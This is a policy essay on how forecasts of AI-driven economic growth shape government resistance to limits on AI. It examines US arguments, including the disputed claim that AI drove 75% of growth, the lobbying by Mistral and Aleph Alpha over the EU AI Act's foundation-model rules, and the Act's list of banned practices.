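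Both answers can be right for different parts of the market. Assistive and specialized systems could probably replace general ones for many current business uses, and for those uses the CFC precedent is encouraging. They are much poorer substitutes for the autonomous workers and researchers that developers hope to sell, so negotiating a limit on those would be more like negotiating the plastics treaty. Governments are also customers, which adds a further difficulty. No country feared that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by continuing to use CFCs, but a government with that fear about AI would not accept a weaker system just because companies could sell it at a profit.

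## How governments use forecasts of AI growth

Before the United States joined the Montreal Protocol, its officials had an estimate of what the treaty would cost. For AI, governments have mostly published forecasts of growth from the technology as a whole, rather than estimates of what a ban on dangerous AI would cost. In January 2026, President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which collects nine forecasts of AI's effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces.

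The lowest forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to make the American economy 0.9% to 1.6% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. The highest for the same period, by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, is 20% to 45%. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than 0.2 percentage points of extra growth each year, and the highest amounts to two to four.

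Acemoglu gets a GDP gain of around 1% by multiplying a few modest numbers. AI could help with about a fifth of the tasks in the American economy, and employers would find it profitable to use AI for about a quarter of those within ten years, or just under 5% of all tasks. If AI makes those tasks about 14% cheaper, productivity rises by roughly 0.7%, and extra investment brings the GDP gain to around 1%. The method counts savings on work people already do and largely leaves out the inventions AI might lead to. Aldasoro and colleagues get their much higher range by assuming that AI affects every sector at least somewhat. Two other forecasts fall between these. Goldman Sachs estimates 7% for the world over ten years, and Alonso and colleagues give a range of 4.7% to 19.5%, depending on whether AI mostly replaces skilled or unskilled workers. For comparison, the council cites an estimate that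 the whole information technology revolution added about 14%.

Eight of the nine forecasts assume that AI replaces human labor only in part. The exception is a 2001 paper by Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% *a year*. The council excludes such AI from its analysis, while noting that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build it. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to restrict dangerous AI, because a capability limit would mainly stop developers from building much stronger models. The table mostly estimates the growth from AI that such a limit would still allow.

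The 2026 Economic Report of the President repeats both the table and the exclusion. Its AI chapter, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the wide range to "the high degree of uncertainty" about AI's economic characteristics. Officials who argue against regulation rarely mention that uncertainty.

### The claim that AI was 75% of growth

On May 3, 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks wrote that AI was "already 75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter, and that stopping its progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March, but *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) still called him a White House adviser in September.

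Bove shows in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026) that the figure has a basis in official statistics. The first estimate of growth for the quarter was 2.0% at an annual rate. Business investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, or 76%.

Those categories are much wider than AI. Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that research and development includes the search for new drugs, and that information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. The calculation also ignores imports, which statisticians subtract because GDP covers only domestic production. If an American company buys a million dollars' worth of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by a million dollars, so the purchase adds nothing to American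 GDP.

Three economists on the Federal Reserve's staff corrected for both problems. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, counted software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. They then subtracted net imports of computers and parts, after scaling the trade figures down to leave out consumer goods. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports what they found for the first quarter, for which the official growth rate was by then 2.1%:

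- AI investment before imports: 0.73 + 0.45 = 1.18 points, or 56% of growth
- Net imports of computers and parts: −0.45 points
- AI's net contribution: 0.73 points, or 35% of growth

So Sacks's figure was about twice theirs. The wider categories account for roughly half the gap, and the imports for the rest.

Even the corrected figure varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, the same categories contributed 0.75 points before imports, but imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. AI's net contribution then grew fivefold in three months, mostly because investment added more and partly because imports subtracted less. The Fed economists call their method imperfect, partly because power facilities also serve factories and homes, and the national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

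Other estimates vary for the same reasons:

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, in Gizmodo | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | No | 92% |
| Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, in Gizmodo | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Sacks's claim, with the data in Bove | First quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software, research and development | No | 76% |
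| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power facilities, computers | Yes | 35% |
| Knightley, broadest measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software, data centers | No | 50% |
| Knightley, preferred measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Yes | 36% |

Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that the figure is near zero because most AI equipment is imported. Goldman's analysts had earlier found a somewhat larger effect. They calculated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points a year to the American economy since 2022, of which official statistics captured only about 0.1 (Fortune, 2025). Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* says zero may be the consensus among sophisticated observers, but argues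 that this figure is incomplete. About a third seems a fair estimate for 2026, since the Fed economists and Knightley reached it separately. The figure for 2025 was probably much lower.

A third of growth is a lot for one technology, but it doesn't support the claim that stopping progress in AI would halt the economy. Even on Sacks's numbers, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5% without AI. The positive shares of growth can also add up to more than 100%, because other items are negative. By Sacks's method, consumer spending made up 54% of first-quarter growth, which brings the total for AI and consumer spending to 130%.

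The arithmetic also holds only if the money would otherwise have sat idle. Knightley thinks AI spending displaced other business investment, which fell year on year for six quarters in a row. Some of that investment might return if AI spending dropped. Companies could also stop developing stronger models while still building data centers to run the ones they have.

The investment figures don't include the effect of share prices on household spending. Technology shares have made American households much richer since late 2022, and Knightley estimates that the resulting spending is worth 0.44% of GDP. A limit on AI that caused those shares to crash would reduce that spending too, though his estimate is generous because it credits the whole rise in household financial wealth to AI.

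### Building data centers and getting more from workers

Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody ever profits from using it. The long-term forecasts are of higher productivity, which means more output from the same labor and equipment. The council blurred the two when it wrote that AI investment had raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, "seemingly ruling out the lowest few estimates" in its table. The council acknowledges in a footnote that this figure comes before any gains in productivity, so a construction boom in 2025 can't disprove Acemoglu's forecast of how much AI will raise productivity by the mid-2030s.

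As of 2026, the best evidence shows no large productivity gains from AI in the economy as a whole. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the gap in growth between them and other industries has stayed about the same. If AI were already having a large effect, that gap should have widened.

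This doesn't contradict the experiments in which AI helps individual workers. The Fed economists note that these usually measure single tasks, such as writing code, and a faster programmer may just wait longer for someone to test the program. Most companies also use AI lightly, which is consistent with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over three years. Past general-purpose technologies took years to raise productivity, and official statistics may miss some gains, especially in services, where falling prices can be mistaken for falling output.

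Recent productivity growth is a hopeful sign. Goldman Sachs (2025) found that output per hour outside farming had grown by 2% a year over the previous five years, against about 1.5% before the pandemic, and thought AI had probably contributed to the technology industry's gains. But those five years began well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Goldman expects the larger boost from AI early in the next decade.

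A strict limit on AI today would have little immediate effect on measured productivity, but it could quickly reduce construction work, chip orders and share prices. Fortune (2026) reports a forecast that the largest cloud companies will invest about $646 billion in 2026, or about 2% of American GDP. The timing matters politically because any slump would come while the politicians who agreed to the limit were still in office, whereas most of the lost productivity would come under their successors.

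The investor Michael Burry thinks this explains Trump's position. *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes him as writing that Trump and his team know AI is the only thing holding up the economy and cannot let the economy fall into recession. Burry is famous for betting on market crashes and has no inside knowledge of the White House. He is also exaggerating, since AI accounts for about a third of growth. But a president could believe Sacks's number, and that belief would affect his decisions more than the correct figure would.

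### Growth as an argument against rules

Sacks was making an economic argument against slowing AI before he published the 75% figure. Toward the end of his time as czar, according to Bove, he told technology leaders and lawmakers that AI was a cornerstone of the economy and attacked efforts to slow it, citing "all the damage that would do to our economic growth."

Trump had used a similar argument against American states. In November 2025 he wrote on social media that AI investment was driving growth and that overregulation by the states threatened it. The next month he issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued in the order that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also gave reasons other than growth. In the post he attacked "Woke AI" and warned that China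 would catch up, and in the order he objected that a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms might force AI models to give false answers. The objection to 50 different sets of rules also supports having a single national standard, which could in principle be strict.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed a coordinated slowdown, and Trump rejected it within two days. Much of his reply was economic. He warned Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose," his term for data centers, and has argued that towns that refuse them will end up "backwards and poor" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'*). He calls data centers "the oil of the next 20 to 25 years" (The Jerusalem Post, *'China, Democrats hoax'*). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy"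 (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

Investors were less alarmed. On September 14, as Wall Street weighed a possible slowdown, Nvidia and other chipmakers fell by more than 3%, but Meta and Google's parent company rose, and some cybersecurity firms gained 15% or more, according to Roytburg. Investors apparently expected a slowdown to hurt data center suppliers more than the technology industry as a whole. One day's prices are weak evidence, though, especially since Trump's opposition had already made a slowdown less likely.

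In the same replies, Trump also argued that only China would be happy about limits and that the danger was a hoax. Neither argument depends on growth. If the danger isn't real, even a limit with little economic cost is a waste, so a president who believes that doesn't need a growth forecast to reject limits. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) writes that Trump is attracted to AI by, among other things, a race that America is winning, a building boom, a rising stock market and the attention of technology billionaires. Basu adds that Trump now sees the boom as his own and the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

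Trump's position then softened a little. On September 29 he announced an accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. He described it as a promise to "self-police," according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In early November, according to 凤凰网, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't make the United States fall behind, but he didn't ask that they leave growth intact.

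Trump returned to economics in his speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19. He called AI the great economic engine, according to Libertad Digital's *Trump defiende la inteligencia artificial* (2026), and the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Both outlets report that he rejected "globalist" regulation, which would mean he objected to foreigners writing the rules, but the White House press pool heard the word as "robust," according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

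### Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have similar hopes for growth but have taken different positions on international rules. Expected growth therefore can't fully explain the American refusals.

When Britain published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, the government cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. It said that the gains, if fully realised, could average £47 billion a year over a decade. The next month, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, a non-binding statement of broad principles. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security, and it didn't cite growth as a reason. Vice President JD Vance did make an economic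 case, telling the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off."

The EU's plans are mostly about catching up. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aims to mobilize €200 billion of investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centers. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 came to more than $470 billion in the United States and roughly $50 billion in the whole EU. Worry about falling behind also led the EU to postpone parts of its AI Act. But it had already passed the act, including a list of banned uses, when its growth was slow and its AI industry small, so a government that expects large gains from AI may still forbid some uses of it.

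China has some of the most ambitious targets. A 2017 plan set a 2030 target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry, and more than 10 trillion including related industries. The government's August 2025 "AI Plus" policy set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Prokerala reports that at a meeting in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth." But at the same meeting, he also urged safety coordination with the United States and human control of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

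China also regulates its own companies heavily. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the government holds them responsible for politically forbidden content. These rules cost money and delay products. China accepts this because it values political control, and a state that also feared losing control of AI itself might accept similar expense and delay. But Xi's support for cooperation may be partly commercial. At a summit in New Delhi in September, he promoted a China-led network of open-source AI for developing countries, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). Such a network would also spread Chinese technology.

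### Growth among the stated reasons

The table sorts the main refusals by the reasons that leaders gave in public.

| Decision | Growth or industry | China or security | Sovereignty or ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stays out of the Paris declaration, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain stays out of the Paris declaration, February 2025 | No | Yes | No, but it called the text unclear on governance |
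| Trump's campaign against state AI laws, late 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trump rejects a slowdown, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, he called the risk a hoax |
| Trump accepts guardrails with a condition, early November 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Trump's speech in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Yes | Not prominent | Yes, if he said "globalist" |

Economic growth is a motive in most of the American cases, but almost never the only one. The United States responded to the Global Call for AI Red Lines by rejecting centralized international control of AI, mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Romoser and colleagues treat China as the key issue in Trump's thinking, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins." Growth and competition with China are also hard to separate, because a larger AI industry brings in money and helps the United States stay ahead of China.

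The administration will restrict a valuable AI product, or its export, when it sees a security reason. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced American chips, according to Business Standard. The rule will probably cost American chipmakers some sales. The government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, ABC News reports. Both measures were far smaller than a general limit on AI capability, and the chip rule was meant to protect the American lead, which a general limit might sacrifice. Still, they make it hard to argue that AI's commercial value rules out any restriction.

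The order of events also suggests that the American government mostly uses forecasts to justify a position it already held. Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI safety order in January 2025, before the building boom became a large part of growth and a year before the council published its table. Basu describes him as an accelerationist from the start. The administration also did not visibly change course when Fed economists cut Sacks's 75% figure to about a third. The growth figures probably still help the administration persuade others, including members of Congress whose voters dislike data centers.

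### The missing estimate

These forecasts can't be used to work out what a particular ban would cost. The Council of Economic Advisers' table compares a world with AI to a world without it, and no government has proposed abolishing AI. Officials do know how to estimate the cost of narrower rules. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000. But that estimate applies to products that remain legal and doesn't include the cost of losing a product to a ban. The American government's calculation for ozone compared the cost of a specific limit with the deaths it would prevent, but there is no well-known equivalent for AI.

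A rough estimate of what a limit on AI capabilities would cost shows why a proper one would be useful. Suppose a limit delayed all of AI's gains by one year. Over time, the United States would lose one year's worth of the full gain. In today's economy of about $32 trillion, that is between $300 billion and $500 billion on Acemoglu's forecast, and between $6 trillion and $14 trillion on Aldasoro and colleagues' forecast. A real limit would cost less if existing models produced much of the gain anyway. It could cost far more if it held back AI that can do all human work, which nearly all of the forecasts leave out.

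The calculation also depends on the harm avoided. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage, according to ABC News. If a one-year delay were certain to prevent one such attack, it might pay for itself under Acemoglu's forecast, but under the higher forecast it would do so only if the damage reached trillions of dollars.

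## Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU's rules for foundation models

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked the EU's AI Act by opposing binding duties for developers of foundation models, which the act calls general-purpose AI models. They wanted to protect Europe's very small foundation-model industry. Two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had lobbied against the duties. The French and German governments saw both companies as possible national champions, meaning companies that a government favors because it hopes they will succeed for the country in an industry.

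The dispute over the rules was about whether developers should have to test their models, document them and report problems. No draft would have banned a model or limited how powerful it could be. Governments that resist such light duties for the sake of their own companies would probably resist a capability limit much harder.

France was protecting the company that Mistral might become, and Mistral's current sales mattered little. The company had existed only since April 2023 and had 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels.

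### From the Spanish plan to the December deal

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its intended use. The law firm CMS explains that this no longer seemed enough after the success of tools like ChatGPT, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for foundation models. Parliament then had to agree on a text with the Council, which represents the member governments and which Spain was chairing.

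Spain circulated a compromise on October 17, Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement that Aleph Alpha co-signed, describes the compromise's three tiers. Developers of all foundation models would document them and report the results of their own tests. "Very capable" models, identified by training compute, would also face red-teaming, in which outside testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The third tier covered systems with many users. Negotiators broadly agreed on a tiered approach on October 24, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. In early November Spain added an enforcement plan that would let the Commission investigate developers and demand access to their models, according to the law firm Akin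 Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

The agreement fell apart on November 9, when France, Germany and Italy turned against any such rules at a meeting of national officials. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have given the act a 10% chance at most.

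On November 18, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The only obligation would be for developers to publish a "model card" for each model, with facts such as its size, intended use, limitations and test results. Codes of conduct would cover the rest, with no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes, the EU could study the failures and then introduce penalties. The three governments also rejected a separate tier for the most capable models. In Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), a Parliament official called this "a declaration of war".

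Another round of talks on November 27 made no progress. Parliament would accept a code of conduct only alongside binding duties, while Spain, now constrained by the three governments, said it would not go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The Commission proposed a compromise that would have required developers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, called this "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted. European elections were due in June 2024, which left little time to negotiate. The final talks opened on December 6 and produced a deal late on December 8.

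| | Spanish plan | Three-country paper | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Documentation and internal tests | Model cards | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Most capable models | Outside red-teaming and other checks | Nothing extra | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| How to identify them | Training compute | No separate tier | More than 10^25 operations of training compute, or a Commission decision |
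| Enforcement | Commission investigations | No sanctions at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The 10^25 threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can try to show that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

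Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company may train a model with a hundred times the threshold amount of computing if it fulfills the same duties. The act comes closest to a ban in Article 93, which lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

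The act spares most developers the heavier duties. Those who publish their models openly, as Mistral often did, are also exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the deal removed most of what Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights, and that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold for the heavier duties at the time. But the three governments had wanted to avoid a higher tier of duties and initial sanctions, and the final act includes a higher tier and fines.

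### Access to ministers

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022, who was close to President Emmanuel Macron. He became a cofounder and shareholder of Mistral and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the French ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues in government. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty." He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI.

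Mistral representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded. Representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, also had dinner with Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterward that he had said something one week and the next week had seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it.

Aleph Alpha had funding from some of Germany's largest companies, including SAP and Bosch. Between June and November 2023, it met ministers and state secretaries 12 times, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. Lobbying papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl show that the company wanted the EU to regulate applications but not models, and the German government adopted that position.

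American companies wanted much the same. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI traveled to Europe to meet senior politicians, and Google's Sundar Pichai saw three commissioners in one day. In an October lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and to leave developers of the most advanced models to a code of practice. It objected to outside red-teaming partly because one tester might see several competitors' secrets, much as drug companies had objected to inspections for biological weapons.

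These similarities don't prove that the companies coordinated, because any developer had reason to prefer a code to a law. But American companies benefited from having European start-ups make the case, since protecting Mistral had much more appeal in Paris than protecting Google.

### The companies' case

In its statement, the European AI Forum warned that extra requirements would raise operating costs and delay products. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research center at Stanford University, tried to check this by assessing proposed disclosures one by one. It judged that most would cost developers very little because they already had the information. It left out lawyers' fees, though, and could not price the duties for the most capable models, which it expected to cost little compared with building such a model.

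In May 2026, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that five of Mistral's 1,000 employees worked on compliance, which includes data protection and copyright as well as the AI Act (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He called this manageable for Mistral but said it would frighten someone starting a company. In his view, regulation favors large companies, which can absorb the cost and employ more lobbyists. He also said the main burden was the lack of a single European market, which forces companies to deal with different tax and employment laws in each country.

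The cost of compliance is a better argument against imposing duties on every model than against the higher tier. In 2023 a company needed tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing to reach the higher tier's threshold of 10^25 operations, so a small firm was unlikely to cross it by accident. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, argued that tiers would help challengers by sparing them the heaviest rules. France and Germany were thus opposing a plan that would have placed the greatest burden on the American rivals of Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

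According to The Decoder, the three governments feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if a code bound only the large, mostly American ones. Mistral also intended to grow, and by outside estimates one of its models passed the threshold in July 2024.

The companies argued on principle that the EU should regulate what people do with AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O told the same inquiry that there are no regulations on hammers, but nobody may hit another person with one. He saw no sense in applying the same threshold to a model that studied clouds for the weather service and one that recommended cat videos. He wrongly said that developers of models above the threshold had to request authorization, when they only have to notify the Commission.

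The hammer comparison works well for social scoring, where the harm lies in what an organization decides to do, but badly for a model that can help many different users attack computer networks, whatever its developer intended. Businesses that build products on a model also cannot easily test it or change how its developer trained it. For this reason, Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argued that the three-country paper would shift costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of their customers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted duties on foundation models, so both sides could claim to speak for small business.

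Aleph Alpha's position was less absolute than its lobbying papers suggest. The statement it signed in October accepted documentation and internal testing for all foundation models. For closed models, it also proposed outside red-teaming before release and independent audits afterward. This was stricter than what the German government asked for a few weeks later. The statement's main criticism was that training compute is a poor guide to risk. Google agreed, and pointed out that better training methods can achieve the same performance with less compute. This criticism is fair, and it would also apply to a treaty that capped training compute.

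The companies' most political argument was about Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. Mensch said that American cloud companies supply 80% of Europe's digital services, and that a foreign supplier could cut off AI that essential services or armies rely on. The three governments similarly wrote that European companies should "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI." This is partly an argument about security, like the American fear of falling behind China. It would be weaker against a treaty that also bound American and Chinese developers. Even the AI Act applies to American models sold in Europe, so in their home market European companies face the same rules as their rivals.

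### How much difference the lobbying made

The timing suggests the companies had a large influence. They lobbied their governments through the summer and autumn, and the governments then adopted their main argument and cited the harm to companies like Mistral. Tech Policy Press says the three countries changed course under pressure from national AI companies.

But the governments had reasons of their own. The Commission had proposed regulating uses of AI two years before Mistral existed, and the Council kept to that approach in 2022. In April 2023, before most of the meetings with Aleph Alpha, an internal German memo recommended that the economy ministry make itself "visible" in AI. Italy also opposed the rules, although neither company was Italian, and so did much of established European industry. The watchdogs that documented the meetings also campaign against corporate influence, and a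 list of meetings cannot show what changed a minister's mind.

Critics of O often quote his remark from 2022, when he was still a minister, that "we need more regulation." O told the Assemblée nationale that his views had not changed at all, and that the rules he opposed entered the negotiations only in 2023. His account is plausible, since he still praises much of the act, though he also had a financial interest by then.

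The companies probably did most to determine which rules the governments fought and when. France and Germany already wanted an AI industry, and the national champion argument worked because it gave them a way to protect it.

Economic resistance to the rules didn't succeed completely, partly because of how the EU makes laws. Parliament had to approve the act, and France, Germany and Italy could not block it in the Council without at least one more country. A government that dislikes a treaty, however, can refuse to join it. The case therefore shows that lawmakers can overcome this kind of resistance, but they relied on voting rules that treaty negotiators lack.

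Some businesses also came to fear having no law. In January 2024, while Germany was still hesitating over the act, the country's AI industry association, the KI Bundesverband (2024), criticized parts of the text but warned that the act's failure might do more damage. Ordinary companies would be left unsure for months about which AI products they could introduce. All 27 governments endorsed the act a week later.

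### The champions after the deal

Both companies accepted the result. Mensch called the act "perfectly manageable," and Andrulis said the current version was "fine." In its official statement, Aleph Alpha (2023) welcomed the deal "moderately" and warned that strict rules could still put Europe at a disadvantage.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models through its cloud service. The deal was awkward for Mistral, which had argued for European independence. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that the talks took place while Mistral was lobbying, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said they had taken "some months of work." Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft.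 The overlap is not evidence that it had, because Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

Mistral has since grown into the champion France hoped for, though it is still much smaller than its American rivals. By May 2026 it was worth €12 billion and was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. O asked whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the AI Act. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that many AI start-ups still appear in France.

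Aleph Alpha did less well. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reported that by January 2025, German and British rivals had faded and Mistral was Europe's main hope. Aleph Alpha is now part of Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, and makes specialized models for companies and governments, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence*. The duties for foundation models took effect only in August 2025, so they can hardly be the main reason Aleph Alpha fell behind, although the prospect of them may have put off some investors.

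### The code of practice and enforcement

The three governments had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties, but the EU ended up with binding duties and a code that helps companies comply with them. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they obey the law. Watchdogs accused large technology companies, particularly American ones, of lobbying to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

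MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Aleph Alpha signed the code, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would, and Meta said it would find its own way to comply. Google and Microsoft also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Although Mistral was evidently willing to accept the rules, the same month it joined Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML in asking the Commission to pause the act for two years, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*.

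The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed duties for high-risk applications, which O regretted because he thinks AI products for children need strict rules. National authorities will supervise most applications, but the German cabinet approved its supervision bill only in February, according to the KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026). Aleph Alpha is still trying to influence how Germany and the EU apply the act. In July it declared in the German parliament's lobbying register, under *praxisnahe und bürokratiearme Umsetzung der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2026), that it wants a practical approach that involves little bureaucracy and protects the interests of developers based in Germany.

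## The EU's list of banned AI practices

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, whatever precautions a company takes. All 27 EU governments accepted it, including those that had opposed the Act's duties for foundation models on behalf of their own AI companies. It is a working example of states with commercial interests in AI agreeing to ban some uses of it.

The European Commission proposed four bans in 2021, the final AI Act contained eight, and an amendment added two more in 2026. The first eight have applied since February 2, 2025, and the newest two since December 2, 2026.

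### What Article 5 forbids

The table summarizes the original text of *Article 5* and the additions in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Banned practice | Business it touches | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal or deceptive manipulation that causes significant harm | Advertising, games, chatbots | Ordinary persuasion |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm | Toys, lending, gambling | The same products without the harm |
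| Social scoring | Credit, insurance, welfare offices | Scores that are fair and relevant to the decision |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Police software | Tools that help officers assess facts linked to a crime |
| Building face databases by scraping photos indiscriminately | Face search engines | Collecting photos of particular people |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Hiring, call center and classroom software | Medical and safety uses |
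| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Camera analytics | Labeling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Surveillance systems | Searches for victims, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent (2026) | "Nudify" apps, image generators | Generators with adequate safeguards |
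| Child sexual abuse material (2026) | The same | Police work and safety testing |

Most of these bans have conditions that protect ordinary business. A bank may still score borrowers on their finances, because the ban on social scoring covers only scores that lead to unfair treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a call center may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. The academic study *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) separates the absolute bans from the relative ones and describes their overall scope as limited.

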